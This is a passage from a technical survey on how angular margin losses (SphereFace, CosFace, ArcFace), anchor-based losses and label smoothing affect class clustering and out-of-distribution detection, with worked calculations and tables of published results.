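In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) trained a face verification system on a dataset of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, excluding anyone who also appeared in the tests. The final layer therefore has no class for the people in the tests. To compare two photographs, the system discards that layer, computes a feature for each photograph, and accepts the pair as the same person if the cosine between the features exceeds a threshold.

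This works perfectly only if the largest angle between two photographs of one person is smaller than the smallest angle between photographs of different people. Softmax only requires each feature to be on the correct side of a boundary between classes, so two photographs of one person can be far apart while photographs of two people on either side of a boundary are close together. *LVFace* (2025) gives the same reason for using margins in recent face models.

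### One formula for three losses

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, combined the three main margin losses in one formula. If θ is the angle between a feature and the weight vector of its correct class, the logit of that class during training is

s (cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃),

and every other class keeps its usual logit, s cos θ_j. SphereFace multiplies the angle by m₁, ArcFace adds m₂ to the angle, and CosFace subtracts m₃ from the cosine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, introduced the last of these.

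The table gives the boundary that a feature of class 1 must cross to score higher for class 1 than for class 2 during training. The last two columns show how far a feature on the arc between the two classes can be from its own class direction.

| Loss | Boundary for class 1 | Classes 90° apart | Classes 60° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized softmax | θ₁ = θ₂ | 45° | 30° |
| SphereFace, m₁ = 4 | 4θ₁ = θ₂ | 18° | 12° |
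| SphereFace, m₁ = 1.35 | 1.35θ₁ = θ₂ | 38.3° | 25.5° |
| CosFace, m₃ = 0.35 | cos θ₁ − 0.35 = cos θ₂ | 30.7° | 9.5° |
| ArcFace, m₂ = 0.5 radians (28.6°) | θ₁ + 28.6° = θ₂ | 30.7° | 15.7° |

Class 2 has the mirror-image boundary, which leaves an empty gap between the two boundaries. ArcFace's gap is 28.6° whether the classes are 90° or 60° apart. SphereFace's gap is proportional to the angle between the classes, so with m₁ = 4 it shrinks from 54° to 36° as that angle falls from 90° to 60°. Wang and colleagues object that this gives the smallest margin to similar classes, which need it most. CosFace's gap grows from 29° to 41° over the same range. If two classes are less than about 49° apart, no feature can meet CosFace's condition, even one exactly on its own class direction.

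The gap that an angular margin imposes between classes exists only during training. At test time the predicted class is the one with the smallest angle, so an unfamiliar input that lands in the gap still gets a label unless a separate score is used to reject it. A margin can therefore help novelty detection only by changing where the network places features.

Liu and colleagues chose m₁ = 4 because they required each class to span a smaller angle than the gap between classes. For two classes 90° apart, m₁ = 4 lets a class span at most 48° and keeps the classes at least 54° apart. With m₁ = 3, a class could span 67.5° and the gap could be as small as 45°. In their tests, accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of face pairs, rose from 97.90% without a margin to 99.42% at m₁ = 4.

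SphereFace is hard to train at this setting. The cosine of 4θ falls only until θ reaches 45°, so Liu and colleagues extended it with a piecewise function that keeps falling. Deng and colleagues found that most features start at 90°, where this function is −3, compared with −0.48 for ArcFace and −0.35 for CosFace. *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes the original method's training as severely unstable and proposes a more stable version. Deng and colleagues avoided the problem by using m₁ = 1.35.

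SphereFace normalizes only the class weights, so the feature's length acts as the scale s. CosFace and ArcFace also fix the feature length. Wang and colleagues explain that a margin makes this necessary. Early in training, subtracting the margin often leaves the correct class with a lower logit than a wrong one, and the network could then reduce the loss by shrinking the feature instead of changing its direction.

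### How much longer does the loss keep tightening?

In the ten-class example from CIDER, a feature lies 21.35° from its own class direction and at right angles to the other nine. At s = 10 (a temperature of 0.1), its loss without a margin is 0.0008. ArcFace adds 28.65° to the angle, making it 50°. The logit for its own class falls from 9.31 to 10 × 0.643 = 6.43, and the loss rises to 0.014, about 18 times as high.

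The pull towards the class is the rate at which the loss falls as the angle shrinks, (1 − p) s m₁ sin(m₁θ + m₂), where p is the training probability of the correct class. The last column of the table is for a feature halfway between its own class and one wrong class, 45° from each.

| Loss | Loss at 21.35° | Pull at 21.35° | Pull at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 3.5 |
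| SphereFace, m₁ = 1.35 | 0.0014 | 0.009 | 10.6 |
| CosFace, m₃ = 0.35 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| ArcFace, m₂ = 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 9.5 |

CosFace and ArcFace pull more than 30 times as hard as plain normalized softmax on a feature that is already well placed. Raising the temperature to 0.5 also keeps tightening the clusters, with a pull of 0.42 at 21.35°, but unlike a margin, it weakens the pull on misplaced features.

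### Sensitivity to the scale, the margin and wrong labels

The extra tightening in this example depends on the scale. Wang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both used s = 64, for training sets with more than ten thousand people. With ten classes at right angles and s = 64, the ArcFace loss is below 0.01 once a feature is within 55° of its class direction, compared with 18.5° at s = 10. A ten-class detector with the face recognition settings would therefore get very little tightening from its margin. *Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?* (2023) warns more generally that if the scale is too large or the margin too small, the probability of the correct class is close to one even at relatively large angles, while too large a margin keeps that probability low.

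The scale may also explain why two face recognition papers report different results for normalized softmax. Both used a ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs and tested on AgeDB-30, a set of face pairs with large age differences. Deng and colleagues, whose standard scale was 64, found that accuracy was 92.3% with ordinary softmax and 88.7% with normalized softmax. In *SFace* (2022), which used a scale of 20 for normalized softmax, the two were almost equal, at 93.2% and 93.3%.

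The best margin also depends on the test. Deng and colleagues compared ArcFace margins from 0.4 to 0.55 on three sets of face pairs and chose 0.5, though accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point. *SFace* used IJB-C, a harder set, at a threshold that accepts one in 100,000 pairs of different people. The table gives the percentage of pairs of the same person accepted.

| Training loss | Genuine pairs accepted |
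|---|---|
| Softmax | 64.6 |
| Normalized softmax, s = 20 | 67.8 |
| SphereFace, m₁ = 1.35 | 46.7 |
| CosFace, m₃ = 0.35 | 75.6 |
| ArcFace, m₂ = 0.3 | 73.6 |
| ArcFace, m₂ = 0.4 | 72.5 |
| ArcFace, m₂ = 0.5 | 70.2 |

SphereFace did much worse than plain softmax here, and ArcFace did worst at the margin Deng and colleagues chose. Tuning a margin is harder for novelty detection, because the OOD inputs needed to find the best one aren't available in advance.

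Too large a margin can also keep training from converging. In theory, CosFace's margin could be as large as 1.11 for ten classes spread as a simplex, but Wang and colleagues' networks failed to converge above 0.45. Wang and colleagues also warn that large margins make training more sensitive to noisy data. The pulls in the table above suggest why. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog" and its feature is halfway between the two classes. ArcFace pulls it towards "dog" almost three times as hard as plain normalized softmax does, and keeps pulling after the feature has entered the dog cluster. The network then has to place some cat-like images deep among the dogs. ArcFace pulls correctly labelled but unusual images in the same way.

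### Do classes outside the training data become tighter too?

A margin is useful for faces only if its effect carries over to new people. Deng and colleagues measured this on LFW, where none of the people appear in the training data. They compared ArcFace with normalized softmax alone, and with normalized softmax plus a term that either shrinks the angle between each feature and its class direction or spreads the class directions apart. The table gives the average angle between a photograph and that person's mean direction, and between each person's mean direction and the nearest other person's. The last angle column is the first angle subtracted from half the second, which corresponds to the margin t/2 − r.

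| Training loss | Within a person | To the nearest person | Half the gap minus the radius | LFW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized softmax | 34.0° | 65.6° | −1.2° | 98.56 |
| With compactness term | 12.9° | 26.3° | 0.2° | 98.75 |
| With separation term | 35.4° | 67.9° | −1.4° | 98.68 |
| ArcFace | 28.1° | 66.6° | 5.2° | 99.53 |

ArcFace tightened the clusters of people not seen in training by about 6° and kept the clusters as far apart as before. The separate compactness term tightened them far more but also moved them closer together, so the margin between them hardly improved. Adding either term to ArcFace did not improve accuracy further.

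Angular margins greatly improve face verification. Wang and colleagues compared three losses on MegaFace, a test with a million distractor photographs, using the same training photographs and 64-layer architecture for each. With the threshold set to accept one false pair in a million, the models accepted 65.9% of genuine pairs with softmax, 85.6% with SphereFace and 89.9% with CosFace.

### Verifying a pair and rejecting an input

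These verification results depend on the angles between photographs of people outside the training set, whereas novelty detection depends on the angles between a new class and the training classes. A network could map all photographs of a new person to a tight cluster that coincides with the cluster of someone in the training set. Verification between new people would still work, but a novelty detector would accept all of those photographs as known.

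The term "open-set" has different meanings in face recognition and novelty detection. Liu and colleagues call face recognition "open-set" when the people in the test set do not appear in the training data, and *Pairwise Similarity Learning is SimPLE* (2023) groups face recognition, image retrieval and speaker verification as open-set recognition problems. In the novelty-detection literature, open-set recognition means rejecting inputs from unknown classes.

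The error rates also differ greatly. Deng and colleagues' largest network accepted 95.6% of genuine IJB-C pairs at a false accept rate of one in 10,000. If different-person pairs are treated as the OOD inputs, its FPR95 would be at most 0.01%, whereas CIDER's on CIFAR-100 is above 40%. Most random pairs of strangers are easy to tell apart, and the network was trained on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. A classifier trained on ten classes is much less likely to learn features that distinguish an eleventh.

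Face identification is closer to novelty detection because it compares a photograph with a gallery of enrolled people and should reject a stranger. Each person added to the gallery adds another chance of a false match. If each comparison had a false accept rate of one in 10,000 and the comparisons were independent, a stranger would match someone 9.5% of the time in a gallery of 1,000 people and 63% of the time in a gallery of 10,000.

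A cosine threshold also may not be the best way to reject unknown faces. *Open-Set Face Identification on Few-Shot Gallery by Fine-Tuning* (2023) cites earlier work in which an extreme value machine trained on the gallery did better than cosine similarity. This classifier models how far each known class extends. Most earlier methods in this field kept the face network fixed and trained a separate classifier to reject unknown faces.

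### Direct tests on unknown classes

Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, tested a margin loss on unknown classes of requests to dialogue systems. They trained a recurrent network on some of the intents in a dataset (what users want, such as booking a flight) and treated the rest as unknown. They trained one version with ordinary softmax and another with CosFace, using s = 30 and m₃ = 0.35.

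Both versions scored inputs with the local outlier factor (LOF), which flags an input as unknown if the training features around it are much less dense than those around its neighbours. Lin and Xu measured performance with the macro-F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are unknown with the share of unknown inputs that are flagged. The table gives their average scores over ten runs.

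| Dataset and share of intents known | Softmax and LOF | CosFace and LOF |
|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| SNIPS, 50% | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| SNIPS, 75% | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| ATIS, 25% | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| ATIS, 50% | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| ATIS, 75% | 38.9 | 39.6 |

The gains are large on SNIPS, whose seven intents come from different domains, and small on ATIS, whose eighteen intents all concern air travel. Lin and Xu note that the ATIS intents are so similar in meaning that unknown ones easily overlap with known ones. Other hyperspherical losses show the same pattern on images, where they mostly improve detection of unknowns that differ plainly from the training classes.

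The test doesn't isolate the margin's effect, because CosFace also normalizes the features and class weights, and Lin and Xu did not try normalized softmax without a margin. The F1 score also depends on the threshold, unlike AUROC. Their MSP baseline scored 0.0 on SNIPS with a quarter of the intents known because it rejected an input only if the top probability was below 0.5, which can't happen with about two known classes.

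Few image studies directly compare margin losses with normalized softmax for rejecting unknown classes. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) uses a margin loss for rejection, training a network with ArcFace and storing the features of a few example images per species. A new image gets the label of the most similar example, or is marked as unknown if no cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Using a margin loss in a working detector doesn't show that the margin improves detection. Testing that would require training with both losses at the same scale and for the same length, then comparing AUROC or FPR95 using the same detection score.

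### Fixed anchors for known classes

A loss designed for open-set recognition provides better evidence that extra tightening helps with unknown images. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) uses unnormalized logits. The logit vector has one entry per known class, and the fixed anchor of class i has 10 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Any two anchors are orthogonal and 14.1 apart.

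Let d_j be the distance from an input's logit vector to anchor j, and y the correct class. The class anchor clustering (CAC) loss is

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + 0.1 d_y.

The logarithm, called the tuplet term, is cross-entropy computed on distances, and it makes the correct anchor the closest one. The last term, called the anchor term, pulls the input towards its own anchor. If an input is at distance 2 from its own anchor and about 14.1 from nine others, the tuplet term is only 0.00005 and has almost no effect. The anchor term is 0.2, and its pull is equally strong at any distance. Like an angular margin, it keeps tightening classes that the network already separates.

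At test time, Miller and colleagues multiply the distance for each class by one minus that class's softmax probability, computed from the negative distances. They reject an input if the smallest product is above a threshold. The table gives AUROC for the same network architecture trained with different losses. TinyImageNet was split into 20 known and 180 unknown classes, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were each split into six known and four unknown. For CIFAR+50, the known classes were the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10, and the unknown classes were 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100.

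| Training loss | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuplet term only | 83.3 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 71.7 |
| Anchor term only | 88.8 | 75.1 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Center loss | 94.1 | 78.6 | 86.3 | 76.5 |
| CAC (both terms) | 94.2 | 80.3 | 87.2 | 77.2 |

Adding the anchor term to the tuplet term raises AUROC by 3.5 to 10.9 points. Center loss, an older face-recognition method that adds to cross-entropy a term pulling examples towards their class centres, comes within 1.7 points of CAC on all four datasets. Tightening the clusters therefore seems to matter more than the exact formula.

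The main gain that Miller and colleagues report is much larger, with an AUROC on TinyImageNet of 76.0% for CAC against 57.7% for a softmax classifier. Several baseline figures lack a spread over trials and appear to come from earlier papers, so part of the gap may reflect differences in training. Even with tighter clusters, known and unknown inputs still overlap a lot. Miller and colleagues measured the overlap between the two groups' distances to the nearest class centre, where 1 means identical distributions. On TinyImageNet, it was 0.984 with cross-entropy and 0.913 with CAC.

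Fixed anchors did slightly better than learned centres on CIFAR-10 (80.3% against 79.1%) and TinyImageNet (77.2% against 76.4%), and slightly worse on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, Feng and colleagues found that learned centres did better than evenly spread fixed ones, so neither choice is clearly better.

### Reciprocal points

Miller and colleagues train the network to place known classes at set locations and leave unknown classes to fall elsewhere. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* that this is a mistake, because a prototype can end up in the region where unknown inputs also land. They show this with a small network trained on handwritten digits, where the features of images from other datasets overlap with the digit clusters.

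Chen and colleagues instead give each class a reciprocal point, a learned vector that represents everything outside the class. Training pushes cat features away from the reciprocal point of "cat", and a further term limits how far they can go, so the features stay within a bounded region. With many classes, the known ones end up around the edge of this region and unknown inputs tend to stay inside it. Chen and colleagues also train a generator to produce confusing images close to the reciprocal points, as substitutes for real unknowns. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, as does the paper that introduced the idea, *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020).

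The design relies on the observation that unknown inputs usually produce shorter features, because they fail to activate a network trained on other classes. CosFace and ArcFace normalize all features to the same length, so unknown inputs cannot collect near the origin. A detector trained with either loss could use feature length only by measuring it before normalization, as Haas and colleagues did.

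## Why does label smoothing make detection worse?

Label smoothing replaces the 0s and 1s in a classifier's training labels with less extreme values. Many recipes for training image classifiers use it by default because it often raises accuracy a little. Like an angular margin, it makes class clusters tighter, but networks trained with it are worse at detecting OOD inputs from their softmax probabilities. In small networks, though, scores based on distances between features mostly improve. The effect on detection therefore seems to depend on both the clusters and how a score uses them.

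### A cap on the gap between logits

With C classes and a smoothing strength a, the correct class gets a target of 1 − a + a/C and every other class gets a/C. For ten classes and the common setting a = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is still cross-entropy, now summed over all classes, and it is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so at the optimum the correct logit exceeds each of the others by

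ln( (1 − a + a/C) / (a/C) ).

At a = 0.1 this gap is ln 91 ≈ 4.5 for 10 classes and ln 901 ≈ 6.8 for 100.

Ordinary labels set no such limit. If all the wrong logits are equal and the gap is g, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + (C−1)e^(−g)), which keeps falling as g grows. Smoothing adds a(C−1)g/C, a cost proportional to the gap. For ten classes and a = 0.1:

| Gap g | Top probability | Loss with ordinary labels | Loss with smoothed labels |
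|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.5 | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.723 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.00006 | 1.080 |

If a training image has a gap of 8, label smoothing pushes it back towards 4.5. New inputs don't get this correction, so their gaps can be larger than 4.5.

The cap conflicts with losses that fix the feature length and use a high scale. Under normalized softmax with ten classes and a scale of 10, a fully collapsed simplex has a gap of 11.1. This exceeds the cap for smoothing at a = 0.1, so smoothing would favour a looser arrangement. The gap could meet the cap if the class weights were only 57° apart instead of the simplex's 96.4°, or if the class weights formed a simplex but every feature was 66° from its own class weight. At a scale of about 4.1, the simplex's gap would equal the cap. The experiments below all use ordinary logits, where the network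 can adjust the scale.

### Why the clusters become tight and evenly spaced

With label smoothing, all nine gaps between a dog image's "dog" logit and its other logits have to equal 4.5. Logits are linear in the feature vector h, so these are nine linear equations, and they generally put every dog image at the same position along the nine directions that distinguish the class weights. Ordinary labels only reward large gaps, so one dog image can have a high "cat" logit and another a high "truck" logit.

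*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) describes the same effect in terms of distance. The squared distance between a feature h and a class weight w_k is ‖h‖² − 2 h·w_k + ‖w_k‖². If the class weights have equal length, classes with equal logits are equally far from h, so smoothing places each image's feature close to its own class weight and equally far from all the others.

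"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" compares features learned with and without smoothing by AlexNet on CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet. For each network, it projects the features of three classes onto the plane through their class weights. Without smoothing, the classes formed broad clusters. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of regular triangles. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and staying at 80.9% on ImageNet. However, the projection shows only directions the classifier uses. A ResNet-18 with ten classes has 503 other directions, in which the equations do not constrain the features.

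The tightening also removes information about how images of one class differ. Without smoothing, ImageNet pictures of poodles varied continuously in how close they lay to the tench, a fish, but smoothing almost eliminated that variation. Müller and colleagues measured the effect through distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's output probabilities. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with ordinary labels and dropout (randomly switching off units) had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Replacing dropout with smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

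Smoothing also improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error fell from 15.0% to 2.4% at a = 0.05, almost as low as the 2.1% achieved by correcting the ordinary network's temperature after training. Müller and colleagues were surprised that such tightly clustered networks were well calibrated. They attribute this to the clusters being tight only on the training images. In the CIFAR-100 network, a cluster that was very tight in training spread towards the centre of the triangle on validation images, covering the full range of confidence.

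### Detection falls as smoothing increases

In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) varied the smoothing strength and measured its effect on detection. They trained a WideResNet-40-2 for 150 epochs on SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), LSUN, Tiny ImageNet, and either SVHN or CIFAR-10.

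Every smoothing strength lowered AUROC, and stronger smoothing lowered it more. As the strength increased, calibration error fell and then rose. For the networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply once the strength passed the point of best calibration. Accuracy at that point was higher than without smoothing on all three datasets, although on CIFAR-10 it fell at strengths of 0.001 and 0.1. Choosing the strength by accuracy or calibration would therefore still have lowered AUROC. Lee and Cheon plot the results without tabulating them and don't name the detection score, though their argument concerns softmax probabilities throughout.

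Their first explanation compares label smoothing with outlier exposure. With smoothing weight a, the loss equals (1−a) times ordinary cross-entropy plus a times the cross-entropy with a uniform target. Outlier exposure applies this uniform target to outliers, whereas smoothing applies it to in-distribution images, so the network learns to treat known classes partly as if they were unknown.

This can't be the whole explanation, because low confidence on ID images doesn't hurt detection if confidence on OOD images falls further. LogitNorm networks have low confidence on ID images and still detect OOD inputs better than ordinary networks do. Smoothing must also change how inputs rank by confidence.

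The second explanation treats smoothing as distillation from a teacher that gives uniform probabilities for every image, so its outputs carry no information about the image. Lee and Cheon tested whether a student inherits its teacher's ability to detect OOD inputs. They fine-tuned a WideResNet teacher with Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, then trained two students on the teacher's output probabilities for ID images only. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

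| OOD data | WideResNet student | DenseNet student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.0 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| SVHN | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.0 | 96.6 | 95.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| LSUN | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The students were not trained on outliers but detected OOD inputs about as well as their teacher, or better. The DenseNet student did so with half as many parameters. Distillation also recovered the accuracy lost through outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.6% for the original network, 75.6% after outlier exposure and 76.8% for the student.

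Soft labels are therefore not harmful in themselves, and the probabilities they assign to the wrong classes can improve a network's detection considerably. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) also cites a 2024 study by Xu and others in which label noise adapted to each example improved OOD detection. But the experiment doesn't explain why uniform soft labels are worse than ordinary ones, since neither contains information about the wrong classes. One difference is that ordinary labels leave the network free to learn which wrong classes an image resembles, while smoothing trains it to make all of them equally unlikely.

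### Uneven pressure on the largest logit

A later paper, *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024), explains more precisely how smoothing changes the ranking. It studies a related problem, rejecting ID images that the network misclassifies, using MSP as the score.

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k − t_k, where t_k is the target. Smoothing replaces t_k by (1−a)t_k + a/C, which changes the gradient by

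a (t_k − 1/C).

A positive value pushes the logit down. The largest logit decides the prediction. With ten classes and a = 0.1, smoothing adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 to its gradient if the prediction is correct, and 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.01 if it is wrong. Smoothing therefore pushes the largest logit down when the network is right, and slightly up when it is wrong.

Xia and colleagues also write the change as a(q − 1/C), where q is the true probability that the predicted class is correct. Suppose the network gives two images the same top probability of 0.8, but one is a clear dog with q = 0.95 and the other is an ambiguous picture with q = 0.3. With a = 0.1 and C = 10, the downward push is 0.085 for the clear dog and 0.02 for the ambiguous picture. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence about four times as strongly on the image whose prediction is more likely to be correct, which makes the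 ranking worse.

To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network on street scenes, changing only the smoothing strength. They avoided augmentations that mix the labels of different images. They measured coverage, the share of inputs the detector accepts, and risk, the error rate among accepted inputs. Smoothing slightly lowered the risk when the detector accepted nearly everything, but raised it at lower coverage. When they required a risk of at most 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero. Smoothing also hurt a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a recurrent network on film reviews and small networks on tabular data, where the effect was weaker.

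The logits on evaluation images matched the predicted pattern. Among images with the same top probability, a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had larger maximum logits on its errors than on its correct predictions. With ordinary training, the maximum logits were about the same for both groups.

### Repairing the ranking after training

Because the logits are larger on errors, normalizing them after training may improve detection. Xia and colleagues subtract the mean from the logits, divide them by their p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values raised to the power p) and use the largest result as the score. They choose p between 1 and 8 on validation data. The method comes from a 2024 study by Cattelan and Silva and, unlike LogitNorm, does not change training.

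Suppose the three largest logits are 5, 2 and 1 for one image and 8, 5 and 4 for another, and the other seven logits are 0 for both. MSP is 0.90 for the first image and 0.93 for the second. With p = 2, the normalized scores are 0.86 and 0.72, so the order reverses. In a smoothed network, the second image, which has larger logits, is more likely to be misclassified.

This correction brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones at low coverage while preserving their accuracy. It barely changed the ordinary networks, whose logit size contains little extra information about errors. Xia and colleagues prove that adding the same positive constant to every logit lowers the normalized score, but subtracting the mean cancels any such constant. The benefit must therefore come from changes in the few largest logits, as in the example. Xia and colleagues report that these logits dominate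 the score in practice.

### How far does this explain OOD detection?

Xia and colleagues leave the effect on OOD detection to future work, but one of their experiments is closely related. They mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and, for each network, accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSP. The table shows the results for the ResNet-50.

| Smoothing strength | Photographs accepted | Errors among them | Sketches accepted | Errors among them |
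|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

Sketches made up 13% of the accepted images without smoothing and 26% at a smoothing strength of 0.3. For the vision transformer, their share rose from 6% to 16%. Smoothing therefore raised confidence on sketches, which look unlike the training photographs, relative to photographs. OOD detection also fails when confidence on unfamiliar images rises relative to familiar ones. But the sketches show known classes, which an OOD detector should accept, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about new classes.

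The gradient argument is also less convincing for OOD inputs. Training includes no OOD images, so smoothing doesn't directly change their logits. The pressure is also uneven only if the network misclassifies some training images or classifies them with low confidence. Once a network fits all its CIFAR-10 training images, each receives the same push of 0.09 on its largest logit. Yet Lee and Cheon found some of their sharpest drops in AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Xia and colleagues themselves suggest that smoothing does less harm on simple tabular data because the networks fit such data well. Uneven suppression may contribute to poor OOD detection, but the CIFAR-10 result probably has another cause as well.

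The repair may not transfer to OOD detection either. Feature and logit length often help to detect OOD inputs, as in LogitNorm and Haas et al., and dividing by length after training discards that signal. Whether the repair helps detection in a smoothed network depends on how much useful information its logit length still holds.

### Distance scores often improve

In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proposed label smoothing to improve nearest-neighbour detection. For each layer, they divided the distance from an input to its nearest training example by the average of that distance over the training data. They then averaged these ratios over several layers, including the logits. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, they trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and LeNet5, a small convolutional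 network, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA (faces labelled as smiling or not).

Smoothing raised AUROC in 26 of the 31 pairs of ID and OOD datasets tested. The table gives some of the results as percentages, averaged over five runs. EMNIST here contains handwritten digits, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
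| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 85.5 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 96.2 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 38.4 | 38.1 |
| MNIST | EMNIST | 96.6 | 95.0 |

The gain on SVHN is large, but the networks are too weak to show whether smoothing helps detection in modern ones. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the score did worse than chance with or without smoothing. The best smoothing strength also varied with the model and data, and AUROC fell again above that strength.

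Bahri and colleagues attribute the gain to unequal contraction. Smoothing shortened nearest-neighbour distances for both ID and OOD inputs, but more for ID inputs. Suppose typical distances are 2 for ID inputs and 5 for OOD inputs. If smoothing multiplies them by 0.4 and 0.7, they become 0.8 and 3.5, and the ratio between them grows from 2.5 to about 4.4. Bahri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for OOD points outside the region of ID features. The proof assumes the unequal contraction, and it doesn't cover a fox whose feature falls inside the dog cluster, because that feature contracts along with the dog features.

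They also measured distance in one layer at a time. In the logit layer alone, smoothing raised AUROC in all seven tests, for example from 92.7% to 97.3% for Fashion-MNIST against KMNIST and from 47.4% to 56.6% for CelebA against CIFAR-10. Smoothing can therefore make logits more useful for detection when the score compares them with the logits of training images.

### Large models trained with smoothing

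Evidence from large models is less direct. Xia and colleagues list model families whose public training code uses label smoothing, including ConvNeXt, EfficientNetV2 and Swin Transformer V2. Müller and Hein tested models from all three. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets for models trained only on ImageNet-1K. For comparison, the last row is a vision transformer from a family for which Xia and colleagues could not confirm that smoothing was used. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis score computed on normalized features.

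| Model | MSP | Energy | KNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 90.9 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 57.0 | 69.3 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 37.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 62.4 | 66.2 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 40.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 65.5 | 49.6 | 48.0 |

In the three families that use smoothing, both kinds of distance score beat both kinds of logit score, and energy did worst. Distance scores evidently still work on these models, but smoothing may still harm them, because no version of the same model without smoothing is available for comparison. Mahalanobis++ also had a similar lead over MSP on other models. The lead was 17 to 22 points in the three families, 16 points for the vision transformer and 18 points on average over all 44 models.

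Energy's failure looks more specific, since it was as good as MSP on average over the 44 models. But smoothing can't be the only cause. Müller and Hein tested a ConvNeXt-B that had first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and energy had an FPR95 of 40.1%, slightly better than MSP's 41.7%. Recipes for these models often mix the labels of different images as well, and Xia and colleagues cite evidence that this can make misclassifications harder to detect.

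### How clusters can tighten while detection worsens

A logit score keeps rising as the network becomes more confident, so a threshold on it never rejects an input for being too confident. With ordinary labels this causes little trouble, because training keeps pushing ID images towards larger gaps between the top logit and the others. Suppose dog images in an ordinary network have a gap of 12 and an OOD image has a gap of 6.3. Their MSPs are 0.9999 and 0.984, so a threshold between the two rejects the OOD image.

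Now suppose smoothing gathers the dogs tightly at a gap of 4.5, while the OOD image stays at 6.3. The dogs have an MSP of 0.91, which is lower than the OOD image's, so any threshold that accepts the dogs also accepts the OOD image. Tightening the dog cluster further doesn't change this. A distance score can reject the OOD image because it is far from the cluster, even though it is on the confident side.

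This account fits the opposite results for MSP and for distances between logits. It also fits the finding that more sketches entered the most confident 10% as smoothing increased. It remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments measured how many OOD inputs exceed the cap. The distance must also include feature length. If an input's feature points in the same direction as the dogs' features but is longer, its distance from them is zero after L2 normalization, so the KNN score of Sun and colleagues would accept it. Bahri and colleagues used plain Euclidean distance, which preserves the difference in length.

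The spread of new ID images also makes detection worse, because these images set the detection threshold. In Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, the validation images spread towards the place where an input that resembles several classes would land. The radius r in the margin t/2 − r can therefore stay large even when the training clusters are almost points.

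## When does tightening the clusters harm detection?

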